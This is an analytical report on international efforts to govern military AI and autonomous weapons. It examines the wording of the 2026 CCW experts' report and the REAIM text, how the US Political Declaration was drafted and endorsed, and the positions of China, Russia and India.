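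According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), autonomous weapons are thought to be militarily useful where an enemy has disrupted communications and a remote operator could not maintain control. It also notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using them.

The chair of the CCW experts, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise, which most states accepted in 2025. The phrase requires control as well as judgment, but how much of each depends on the situation. One government could say that a drone in a crowded city needs a constant link to its operator, and another that a jammed front line justifies almost no control after launch. India and Israel had reservations, asking whether the phrase would require control and judgment during design and deployment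 as well as use.

The choice of words reflects a legal disagreement. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that humanitarian law already requires human control and judgement, if only implicitly. The United States regards control and judgement as useful ways to comply with the law, but not as legal requirements. If Austria is right, a state that fields a weapon without adequate human control is already breaking the law, even without a new treaty. The US position would let that state comply by other means, such as using a very accurate weapon in an area without civilians.

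Russia's position would leave governments the most freedom. Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. A state could then adopt any of the three formulas and interpret it as it pleased.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though they actually finished in the early hours of the next day, after the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". The report lists elements for a possible instrument but leaves open whether it should be binding.

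The group's characterisation of autonomous weapons is probably its most useful result. The name still includes "lethal", and the tasks are still to identify, select and engage. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the group understood the paragraph to depend on what a system "is capable of" doing, rather than on its primary function or the purpose for which engineers designed it. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on either. A government therefore cannot exempt a drone by calling it a surveillance aircraft if the drone can also find and attack targets by itself. It also cannot exempt a system simply because the system does not kill.

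The chair also clarified that a weapon may fall outside the characterisation if people choose its targets in advance, for example when officers pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it. If they instead set it to attack any tank it finds, it stays within the characterisation, because the weapon itself selects which tanks to attack. This seems a reasonable way to separate ordinary guided weapons from autonomous ones, though there will be borderline cases, such as a formation that mixes with other vehicles while the weapon is in flight.

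The group also agreed that compliance with the law requires "control and human judgment", a phrase that American, Brazilian and Norwegian delegates all used the following week. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but "human" now comes directly before "judgment" only. Italy said people exercise both "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. A state might argue that a timer or geographical limit set before launch is indirect control. France, however, took the report to confirm that humans exercise control over these systems.

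Agreement came at the expense of several provisions in earlier drafts.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Making and selling unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them | No such paragraph |
| Unpredictable effects | A ban on use where the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | No separate ban |
| Technical qualities | Requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No such requirements |
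| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Modified systems | Review of changes with a "significant impact" on targeting or effects | Left for later work |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil complained, not quite accurately, that reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in every previous draft. The December 2025 text did not require them, although it did call for operators to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. The chair added the requirements in 2026, and they lasted only a few months.

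The states that wanted a less demanding text had legal arguments. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not consider terms such as predictability to be agreed concepts in humanitarian law. The American delegate wanted the text to state existing legal principles accurately and to make clear which statements were not existing law. This is a fair concern, because states belong to different treaties and have not all accepted the same rules.

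That concern explains some of the cuts better than others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects because it put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if its effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. A lawyer could reasonably object to the draft's wording, because it also required users to be able to anticipate the effects and because the United States is not a party to the protocol. But the group could have corrected the wording and kept the ban, so the legal argument does not fully explain why the ban disappeared.

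The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing because of a dispute over its verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he thought "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. He left the matter to any future negotiations. States therefore agreed on rules about using unlawful autonomous weapons, but not on a rule against building or exporting them.

One adjective can affect which weapon modifications a state reviews. Under the December draft, states would review changes that had a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, wanted to remove "significant" because it feared states would interpret the word too permissively. A developer might update a drone's software every week and judge each update insignificant, even if the drone behaved very differently after a year. The negotiating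 group could not agree on when and how to review modifications.

The text's scope is also open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch says the final text covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The chair's phrase was "international law applicable in armed conflict", which some lawyers would take to include human rights law that continues to apply in wartime. Under either reading, the requirement does not apply to a police force that uses an autonomous weapon in peacetime.

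The earlier drafts also had gaps. The ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the others to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. The July 2026 draft contained neither rule, and the final report contains no ban on anti-personnel systems.

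States can also qualify a text without changing it. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye put on record that paragraphs containing "must" reflect existing obligations only, and apply to each state according to its own treaties. It added that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Other governments therefore cannot cite Türkiye's support as evidence that it accepted new rules, which was presumably its aim in making these statements.

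Norway said that "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie" has yet to be determined. The legal status of any future instrument also remains undecided after the November 2026 review conference.

### The hedges in the REAIM text

The disputes in Geneva were mostly about which weapons and duties to include. *Pathways to Action*, the 2026 REAIM text, covers almost everything an armed force might do with AI, so its qualifiers matter more than its definitions. Before the first recommendation, the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take the steps that follow. Even the firmest recommendations, which use verbs such as "ensure" and "maintain", are therefore invitations from states to one another and to companies and universities.

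The hedges in the individual recommendations come on top of this.

| Recommendation | Qualifier | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | "Consider" | Discuss an assessment and decide against it |
| Make chains of command clear | "Encourage" | Issue advice and leave the chain unclear |
| Certify systems after testing | "where appropriate" | Decide that certification does not suit its software |
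| Take confidence-building measures | "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" | Take none |
| Share policies and legal review methods | "where consistent with national security" | Classify them all |
| Exchange visits to facilities | "where feasible and consistent with national security" | Refuse every visit |
| Set up crisis communications | "Considering" | Have no hotline when a crisis begins |

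Outsiders can hardly ever observe whether a state has followed a recommendation to "consider" something. A ministry could consider risk assessments in one short meeting and truthfully report that it had followed the recommendation. "Encourage" is weaker than it appears when the state could take the step itself. For example, a government that wants a chief responsible AI officer in its defence ministry can appoint one.

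Each state decides for itself what is "appropriate" and what is consistent with national security, because neither qualifier specifies who decides. In the recommendation on sharing information, states are invited, as applicable, to share "appropriate" information, voluntarily, as appropriate and where consistent with national security. A recommendation with so many qualifiers would be difficult for any state to breach, so it fails the specificity test.

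Some passages are firmer. States should "maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle", including mechanisms for reporting incidents. They should also ensure that operators are trained before they use a system, and that states and individuals remain accountable for decisions. A military with no audit trails would plainly be ignoring the text, though few outsiders would know.

The firmer verbs tend to go with internal practices such as training and record-keeping, while the recommendations that other governments could most easily check, such as visits and crisis communications, are heavily qualified. Risk assessments are an exception, being both internal and hedged. One would expect this pattern from governments that wanted credit for responsible behaviour without outside scrutiny, but also from sincere governments with real secrets, because a visit to a military AI laboratory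 could reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

A security exception can be stricter than this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may restrict inspectors' access to protect sensitive information, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. *Pathways to Action* lets a state refuse a visit on national security grounds without offering anything in its place. It could have asked for a substitute, perhaps a written description of the state's testing methods.

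### Whether vague wording hardens

Diplomats can reasonably reply to these criticisms that a precise text with only a few supporters may achieve less than a vague one that includes the main military powers, and that the vague text can become stricter later. Singapore argued similarly in September 2026 that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most significant capabilities stayed out. The CCW report won the consent of the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which a ban on anti-personnel systems would almost certainly not have done.

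Vague agreements sometimes lead to binding ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer asked its parties to take "appropriate measures" and set no targets for cutting production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Two years later, many of the same states agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. But they had growing evidence of damage and could measure each country's production of the chemicals, whereas no one can count autonomous targeting software in the same way.

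The CCW's record gives the argument some support. In 2019 the experts had only 11 brief guiding principles, and India says that the 2026 elements "build upon and concretize" them. The characterisation is much more detailed than anything in the principles. But states can also soften a vague text. The text became more demanding between December 2025 and the summer of 2026, then lost many of the additions in the final week, when consensus mattered most.

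Vague wording also may not persuade more states to endorse a statement. *Pathways to Action* is full of exceptions, yet neither the United States nor China endorsed it. If they declined because of the forum or the sponsor, softer verbs could not have persuaded them, and the states that did endorse it accepted weaker wording for little gain.

The effect of vague wording depends on which words are vague. "Context-appropriate" sets a standard but leaves its exact requirements open, so later texts can add examples, such as a maximum time without human contact. India and the United States have both suggested that states exchange information on how they put their obligations or the agreed elements into practice, which could supply such examples. Colombia wants future work to build on both the text and the chair's interpretation of the characterisation. If other states accept this, a government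 will find it harder to claim later that a weapon's official purpose exempts it.

An explicit exception is more likely to become established. Once states have repeatedly agreed to share information only where consistent with national security, a government that refuses to share it can cite those texts in its defence. Narrow definitions can have a similar effect. If a treaty adopted China's five criteria for autonomous weapons, it would clearly ban a weapon that no state wants, and states with more useful autonomous weapons could point out that the treaty did not cover theirs.

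## How the United States offered its own policy as a world standard

Most of the wording of the 2023 Political Declaration comes from rules the Pentagon had already written for itself. The oldest is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed in November 2012. Its first version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces fielded it. They had to confirm, among other things, that the weapon would finish an attack within the time its commander intended, and would otherwise stop or request instructions from an operator.

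Several kinds of weapon were exempt from this review and needed no senior approval. They included operator-guided missiles, systems that jammed equipment without destroying it, and supervised systems that defended a base or a crewed ship against a sudden attack, as long as these supervised systems did not select people as targets. The deputy secretary could also waive the review, except for its legal part, when there was an urgent military need.

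The review process may have been little used. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through the process. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. The process may have deterred the services from proposing such weapons, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted to build, but outsiders could not tell which.

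### From five principles to a draft for other states

In February 2020 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, adopted five ethical principles for AI, following recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body. They apply to combat and non-combat uses alike, according to JAIC's *A Closer Look*, an explanation from the Pentagon's AI centre of the time. AI should be:

- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
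- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

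NATO adopted principles similar to the Pentagon's in October 2021. The Pentagon then wrote its own five principles into the revised Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) tightened some of the 2012 rules and loosened others. A weapon that has already passed review now needs a new one if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. Supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels became exempt. The 2023 text also drops the requirement that operator-guided weapons on uncrewed craft not pick new targets if they lose contact with their operators. The waiver no longer makes an exception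 for legal reviews, although a separate paragraph still requires them.

Three weeks after the revision, the State Department brought a draft list of twelve practices to the Hague summit. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states "to join us in implementing international norms", according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the draft "essentially restated" principles from other US policy documents and that no other country publicly signed it. As late as October 2023, the State Department had not announced any endorsing states.

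### What changed before other states joined

The final text of November 2023 has ten measures. The drafters removed a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, moved a promise of further discussions into a separate list of commitments, and reworded most of the rest. The table compares the February practices, as reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, with the final text in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

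| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | "Effective steps" so that AI will "only" be used lawfully | "Appropriate steps" so that AI will be used lawfully |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Care | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation | The same, but auditable by "relevant defense personnel" |
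| Deactivation | Design systems so that people can switch them off | "Appropriate safeguards", with switching off as an example |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |

Most of these changes made the text less demanding. Dropping the export clause was a real loss, because many armed forces will buy military AI from abroad and depend on the seller for documentation and testing. The February text only asked states to discuss exports, but that would at least have put the subject on the agenda.

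A few additions strengthened the text. States should now train people to resist automation bias and consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians. Endorsing states also promise to "release appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, which partly makes up for the lost duty to publish their principles. The revision also replaced "deliberate" steps against bias with "proactive" ones, the word NATO uses.

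The removal of "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Declaration is harder to explain as American self-interest, because Washington had long defended the phrase in Geneva. Some governments that preferred "meaningful human control" may have been unwilling to sign a text containing the American phrase. If so, the United States gave up its preferred wording to gain endorsements, and the Declaration was partly negotiated, although it began as an American draft.

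### The ten measures and their American sources

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes the Declaration as "internationalizing" Pentagon and NATO texts. Steene and Jenks draw several of the connections to those texts in their commentary, and others are clear from the wording. For instance, the measures on well-defined uses and on testing follow the "reliable" principle almost phrase by phrase.

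| Measure | US rule it resembles | What a state without such a rule would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement the principles | The 2020 principles and a 2022 plan for carrying them out | Write a policy for its armed forces and give someone responsibility for it |
| B. Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep use lawful | Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's law of war programme | Begin legal reviews, or choose another step such as training |
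| C. Have senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | The two senior approvals for autonomous weapons | Give senior officials this job, under any procedure it likes |
| D. Minimise unintended bias | "Equitable" principle | Look for bias in data and results |
| E. Exercise appropriate care | The 2012 directive and the "responsible" principle | Instruct staff to take care, to a standard it sets itself |
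| F. Let defence staff audit methods and data | "Traceable" principle | Obtain records from developers, including foreign suppliers |
| G. Train those who use AI or approve its use | Operator training under the directive | Set up courses for operators and commanders |
| H. Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" and "governable" principles | Decide what a system is for before building or buying it |
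| I. Test systems throughout their lives | "Reliable" principle and the directive's testing rules | Test before fielding, and check again as the software changes |
| J. Add safeguards against failure | "Governable" principle | Require an off switch or another suitable safeguard |

The United States could endorse nearly all of this without changing anything. The main exception is measure C, which covers all high-consequence AI. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it leaves out cyber tools and programs that recommend targets for officers to strike. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies governed cyber tools. Measure C added a requirement for the United States only if the Pentagon did not already have senior oversight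 of targeting software under some other rule.

A state that starts with no rules has much more to do, at least if it takes the text seriously. Suppose a small army with no AI specialists buys surveillance drones with software that recognises vehicles. Under measure H, it should write down that the software is for surveillance, and should not start using it to choose targets for artillery. Paul Dean, a State Department official, said of the measure in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) that Washington did not want countries to buy AI applications and then use them in ways their designers never intended, because of the risk of mistakes. The army would also need to train the officers who read the drones' reports, obtain enough documentation to audit the software, and check that updates had not made it worse.

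A state could do far less than the US rules require and still claim to comply with the Declaration. The Declaration adopted the general principles in those rules but left out the procedures that make Directive 3000.09 fairly specific. It does not specify which officials should approve a system, or when, and it does not require a weapon to stop if it cannot finish an attack within the area its commander intended. Steene and Jenks think the Declaration's measure C calls for senior officials to go beyond general oversight of the defence establishment. But a minister who received one briefing a year on AI projects could call that oversight "appropriate", and nothing in the text would clearly prove the minister wrong.

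The commentary also says that Measure F is not meant to suggest that anyone outside a state's defence establishment should be able to audit its systems. A government can therefore comply fully without giving a rival, or even an ally, any evidence that it has done so. But the commentary defends some qualifiers well. The word "unintended" before "bias", for example, allows an army to deliberately favour air defence specialists in a promotion system, and no developer could eliminate unintended bias completely.

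### Who endorsed it

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 46 states, including the United States. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), published by the Pentagon's news service on 22 November, put the total at 47. The total reached 53 by mid-March 2024 and 54 during a meeting of the endorsing states that month. By late November 2024, the State Department's public list had 58 states. Israel told the UN in 2025 that it had "recently endorsed" the text.

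Of the 45 partners on the November list, 28 belonged to NATO. Norway and Poland were the only NATO members not on it. The other 17 partners included close US partners in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), European states outside NATO such as Austria, Ireland and Malta, and four African states (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco). The list had no Latin American country, but the Dominican Republic joined by the following March, as did Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine. In May Dean said that the endorsers came from every UN regional group and were at different stages of using military AI.

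US officials liked to point out that the group was wider than the usual American allies, but it had large gaps. Breaking Defense noted in March 2024 that China, Russia, India, Iran, North Korea and most Arab and Muslim-majority states were absent. The South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* also drew attention to China's absence. China had endorsed the Call to Action, so it was willing to sign a general text on responsible military AI, but it may have been unwilling to join a process that Washington ran. Dean said the group was open to constructive contributions from any country, but a latecomer would have had to accept measures that the United States and its partners had already settled.

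The number of endorsements is also a poor measure of how much practice changed. NATO members already had principles much like the Declaration's, so most of the European endorsers took on few new commitments by signing. San Marino, another endorser, has almost no armed forces to which the measures could apply. Practice was most likely to change in states that had some money for military AI but no policy yet, and these were a minority of the endorsers.

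### What the endorsing states did together

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* records 161 representatives from 60 countries, in person or online, so at least six countries that had not endorsed the text took part. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the measures into national policy. Pentagon staff presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, online guidance they had released the previous November. Delegates repeatedly raised the problem of unintended bias, which could lead a targeting system to mistake civilians for fighters.

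Three working groups, on accountability, oversight and assurance, presented plans for the coming year. Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to chair them, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use* (2024), a note from the law firm Akin Gump. The topics roughly match the measures on who answers for a system's actions, which officials supervise it, and how to test it.

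A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the United States wanted a plenary every year, hosted by other endorsing states. Between plenaries, smaller groups would run workshops and wargames and report back. The official also thought the invitations had been useful because each government had to work out which of its agencies dealt with military AI. This benefit is modest but plausible, since some of the governments may never have considered the question before.

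The groups do not appear to have published any results. They met in private, and armed forces rarely publish their testing methods, so members may have exchanged useful material that was never released. But other governments could not learn from the working groups whether any member had met its commitments. The Declaration did not require members to report to the group either, and it let each member decide what information was "appropriate" to release.

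### Safety practice or cheap legitimacy

US officials presented the Declaration as a way to spread good practice before bad habits set in. Wealthier armed forces had experience of testing and reviewing AI, while others were about to buy it without any. Those others could copy a policy more easily than they could write one. The United States would benefit too, because it fights alongside many of these armed forces, and a partner's faulty system could hit American troops or start a crisis that drew them in. On this account, the measures' resemblance to US rules is no reason to object to them, since a government that wants to share safety practices will naturally start with the ones it knows.

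Critics thought the United States was trying to set rules without accepting any itself. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an official of Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a Chinese analyst named Jin criticized US policy more broadly, arguing that Washington builds "small-circle" rules among its allies and poses as a responsible user of AI while avoiding real constraints.

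The criticism that endorsing the Declaration demanded little of the United States is largely correct. The Pentagon had written the substance of the measures before it asked anyone else to accept them, so the United States would have signed whether or not it intended any new restraint. The Pentagon's rules do impose some restraint, because a second set of approvals for an autonomous weapon can delay or stop a bad project. But that restraint came from the directive, and the Declaration only publicized it.

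US officials were open about competing over norms. Dean told reporters that this was "an opportunity to shape the international normative system on military artificial intelligence". He presumably also thought the rules he was promoting were good. Competing over norms and promoting good rules conflict only when spreading a practice would disadvantage the sponsor. The export clause may have been such a case, since a serious rule on exports could have restricted American companies.

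There is less evidence that the Declaration prevented a treaty, though the motive is plausible. The United States opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and in May 2023 it joined six other states in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. A government under pressure to negotiate a ban could cite the Declaration's more than 50 endorsing states as proof that it was already acting. But a State Department official denied wanting to bypass or undermine the UN talks. The text says that its promises are "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, and it applies to logistics and personnel software, which no weapons treaty would cover.

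The behaviour of treaty supporters is better evidence than these statements of intent. Austria endorsed the Declaration in November 2023 and agreed to help chair a working group. That same autumn, it began its series of General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. If the Declaration was supposed to draw governments away from a treaty, it failed with Austria, the government that mattered most. It might still have weakened support for a treaty among less committed governments, but the consensus rule was already a much larger obstacle to the treaty talks in Geneva.

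### After the sponsor stopped

The process ended before the argument was settled. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, from February 2026, says that it stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. A July 2026 Just Security article reported that the United States had suspended its efforts "despite considerable traction among like-minded states". Neither article mentions a formal withdrawal, so the US endorsement may still formally stand even though the work has stopped.

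The original promise may have been sincere, since different officials with different aims were in charge by then. Patell and Guest's type shift problem describes the case well, because other governments may have judged the Biden administration's intentions correctly in 2023 and still have been wrong about the United States in 2025. The new administration could simply stop calling meetings, without having to repeal a law or persuade Congress.

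The domestic rules had proved more durable. The Obama administration issued Directive 3000.09, the first Trump administration kept its substance and added the five principles, and the Biden administration combined the two. Three administrations with very different foreign policies therefore contributed to the text that became the Declaration. Pentagon officials had their own reasons to want weapons that work as intended, whoever was president, but no comparable group depended on the Declaration's annual plenaries. A later administration can also rewrite the directive, but only by issuing a new one.

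Some of what the Declaration achieved can survive without American support. Each endorsing state made its own promise to implement the measures, and nothing in the text makes that promise depend on American participation. A country that wrote a military AI policy in 2024, or began to train its officers about automation bias, still has the policy and the trained officers. Dutch or South Korean officials can also still quote the text to remind American counterparts that the United States helped write these standards, although this is unlikely to embarrass an administration that does not value them.

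The joint work is more fragile. The Declaration has no secretariat, no budget and no rule about who convenes the next meeting, and the State Department had done most of the organising. The plan for other states to host plenaries could have kept the work going. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal were already chairs and could have called a meeting without American permission, but none seems to have taken over. Perhaps they saw little point in a US-led process without the United States, or did not want to annoy Washington by continuing it.

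The Declaration's remaining work is most likely to continue through the REAIM summits. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the summits could take over some of its capacity-building work and offer it to middle powers and countries of the global south. Horowitz presented the revised directive when he was at the Pentagon, so he has a stake in the approach continuing, but the proposal is practical. The summits have hosts other than the United States and include companies as well as governments. They would have more trouble replacing the Pentagon's years of experience in testing and reviewing these systems, which many of the smaller states had joined the Declaration hoping to learn from.

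## What national position papers claim: China, Russia and India

China, Russia and India did not join the American-led Political Declaration, but each has published its own views on how armed forces should use AI. Each wrote its papers alone, so it could ask for exactly the rules it wanted. All three ask much more of other countries than they promise to do themselves.

### What 31 governments told the UN

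The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) reproduces the views on military AI, excluding autonomous weapons, that 31 governments had sent the Secretary-General by 11 April. The United States did not reply, and Egypt was the only African country that did.

Many of the governments wanted humans to keep control of military AI and responsibility for what it does. Several feared that faster decisions could turn a misunderstanding into a war, or that terrorists could get the technology. The governments also broadly accepted that humanitarian law applies. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, later said there was "universal agreement" on that point, NDTV reported. These positions are so widely shared that they reveal little about any one government. The governments differed more on the subjects in the table.

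| Subject | China | Russia | India | Some other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Humans control "relevant" weapon systems | Humans keep control, by methods each state chooses | Human judgment and oversight are essential | Indonesia wants "meaningful" control, but also agreement on what that entails |
| "Responsible" use | In favour | A Western concept without consensus | In favour | Singapore and Greece are in favour |
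| New rules | Frameworks based on broad consensus | No convincing grounds for new restrictions | "Appropriate" regulation that respects national jurisdiction | Serbia wants mandatory frameworks; Egypt wants to ban some autonomous weapons |
| Human rights | Military AI should respect them | Not a sufficient basis for restrictions | No mention | Argentina and Indonesia want states to respect them |
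| Access to technology | Rules should not hinder innovation or peaceful uses | Definitions should not limit technological progress | States must not restrict access for development | Egypt opposes discriminatory export controls |

Governments with very different aims complained about access to technology. Egypt and Indonesia want stricter international rules as well as fair access, so the complaint is not simply an excuse for avoiding regulation. But Russia uses it mainly to argue against new rules.

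### China and "absolute military advantage"

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted the country's first position paper on military AI to the CCW review conference in December 2021, as Zhao (2021) reported in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers eight subjects, from strategic security to international cooperation. It phrases almost every demand as something "countries need to" do. China made no separate promise about its own armed forces, so the paper commits China only as one country among many.

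China's main demand was that "major countries" in particular should "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". Neither the 2021 paper nor China's 2025 submission to the UN defines this phrase, but it presumably means a lead so large that rivals could no longer defend themselves or retaliate. Chinese diplomats use similar words about the United States. In Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, attacks American spending on nuclear forces and the Golden Dome missile defence system.

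The slogan has a serious security argument behind it. If AI helped one country find most of its rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines, the rival could lose its nuclear weapons in a first strike. It would therefore have reason to build many more or to launch them early in a crisis, which would put both countries in greater danger, including the one with the better technology. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and more reason to fear such a strike. Other governments share part of this concern. Greece, an American ally, told the UN that efforts to maintain military superiority could fuel an arms race, though it did not ask anyone to give up superiority.

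In the 2021 paper, China also asked richer states to help developing countries govern AI, and called for an end to "man-made barriers" in science and technology. This position was popular among states that fear export controls and useful to China, whose technology companies already faced American restrictions. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concluded in *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that Beijing wanted to project itself as a responsible international player. That is probably right, but the same could be said of almost any government that publishes such a paper, including India's.

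Bruun and colleagues date China's Global AI Governance Initiative to 18 October 2023, three weeks before the United States issued the final text of the Political Declaration. The initiative is mostly about civilian AI, but one clause asked all countries, and major powers in particular, to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI. Although this clause added nothing of substance to the 2021 paper, the UN's 2025 report listed China's initiative alongside REAIM and the American declaration.

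### "Human-centered" military AI

China calls its general approach "human-centered military AI". The Chinese phrase in its 2025 submission, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, is *yi ren wei ben*, roughly "taking people as the basis". Under this principle, humans should bear final responsibility and control the relevant weapons, and military AI should respect human dignity and rights.

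The aims of benefiting people and keeping them in control can conflict. A drone that attacks without an operator might harm fewer civilians than a tired soldier would, but it would also reduce human control. Nor would human control prevent harm if an officer personally approved every strike in a reckless campaign. China does not explain which aim should take priority, or which weapons count as "relevant".

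The 2025 submission was also less demanding than the 2021 paper. In 2021 China asked states to:

- try to ensure that humans could suspend relevant weapon systems at any time;
- show more "self-restraint" in AI research and development;
- restrict the military use of AI data;
- avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences.

The 2025 text omits all of these requests and instead says risk reduction should not hinder innovation. China cited the 2021 paper with approval in 2025, so it has not withdrawn the requests. But it gave no reason for omitting them, even though they included some of its most concrete proposals.

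Chinese officials have since applied the idea of human control more widely. In March 2026, when a journalist asked about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against giving AI too much influence over decisions in war or letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. This criticism would apply to targeting software as well as autonomous weapons. In September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that humans must always keep the power to make the final decision, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), though an officer who approved every target the software recommended would still formally have that power.

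Fu also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but in the same speech he promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed. China also deals with Washington directly, and in May 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

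### Intelligentization without an arms race

At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, China pledged to "advance military intelligentization", stay out of any AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency", according to an official readout that Geopolitechs translated. Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry led its delegation.

Intelligentization is the Chinese military's term for using AI and other advanced technologies in defence. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, President Xi Jinping has urged the armed forces to speed it up, and Chinese strategists hope it will help them catch up with or even surpass the United States. General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake" competitors.

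China can make a reasonable case that the two pledges are compatible. A country that ignored AI while its rivals adopted it would become vulnerable, and a country can modernise its army without trying to outbuild everyone else. For decades China kept a much smaller nuclear arsenal than it could have afforded, although it has expanded that arsenal quickly in recent years.

China said it would set the pace of its modernisation according to "global trends in military transformation" and its own security needs. The United States strongly influences those trends, so this policy allows China to respond to each American advance with one of its own. If the United States follows the same policy, the result is an arms race, even if both governments sincerely believe they are only keeping up. China offered no limit on spending or numbers that would show when modernisation had become an arms race.

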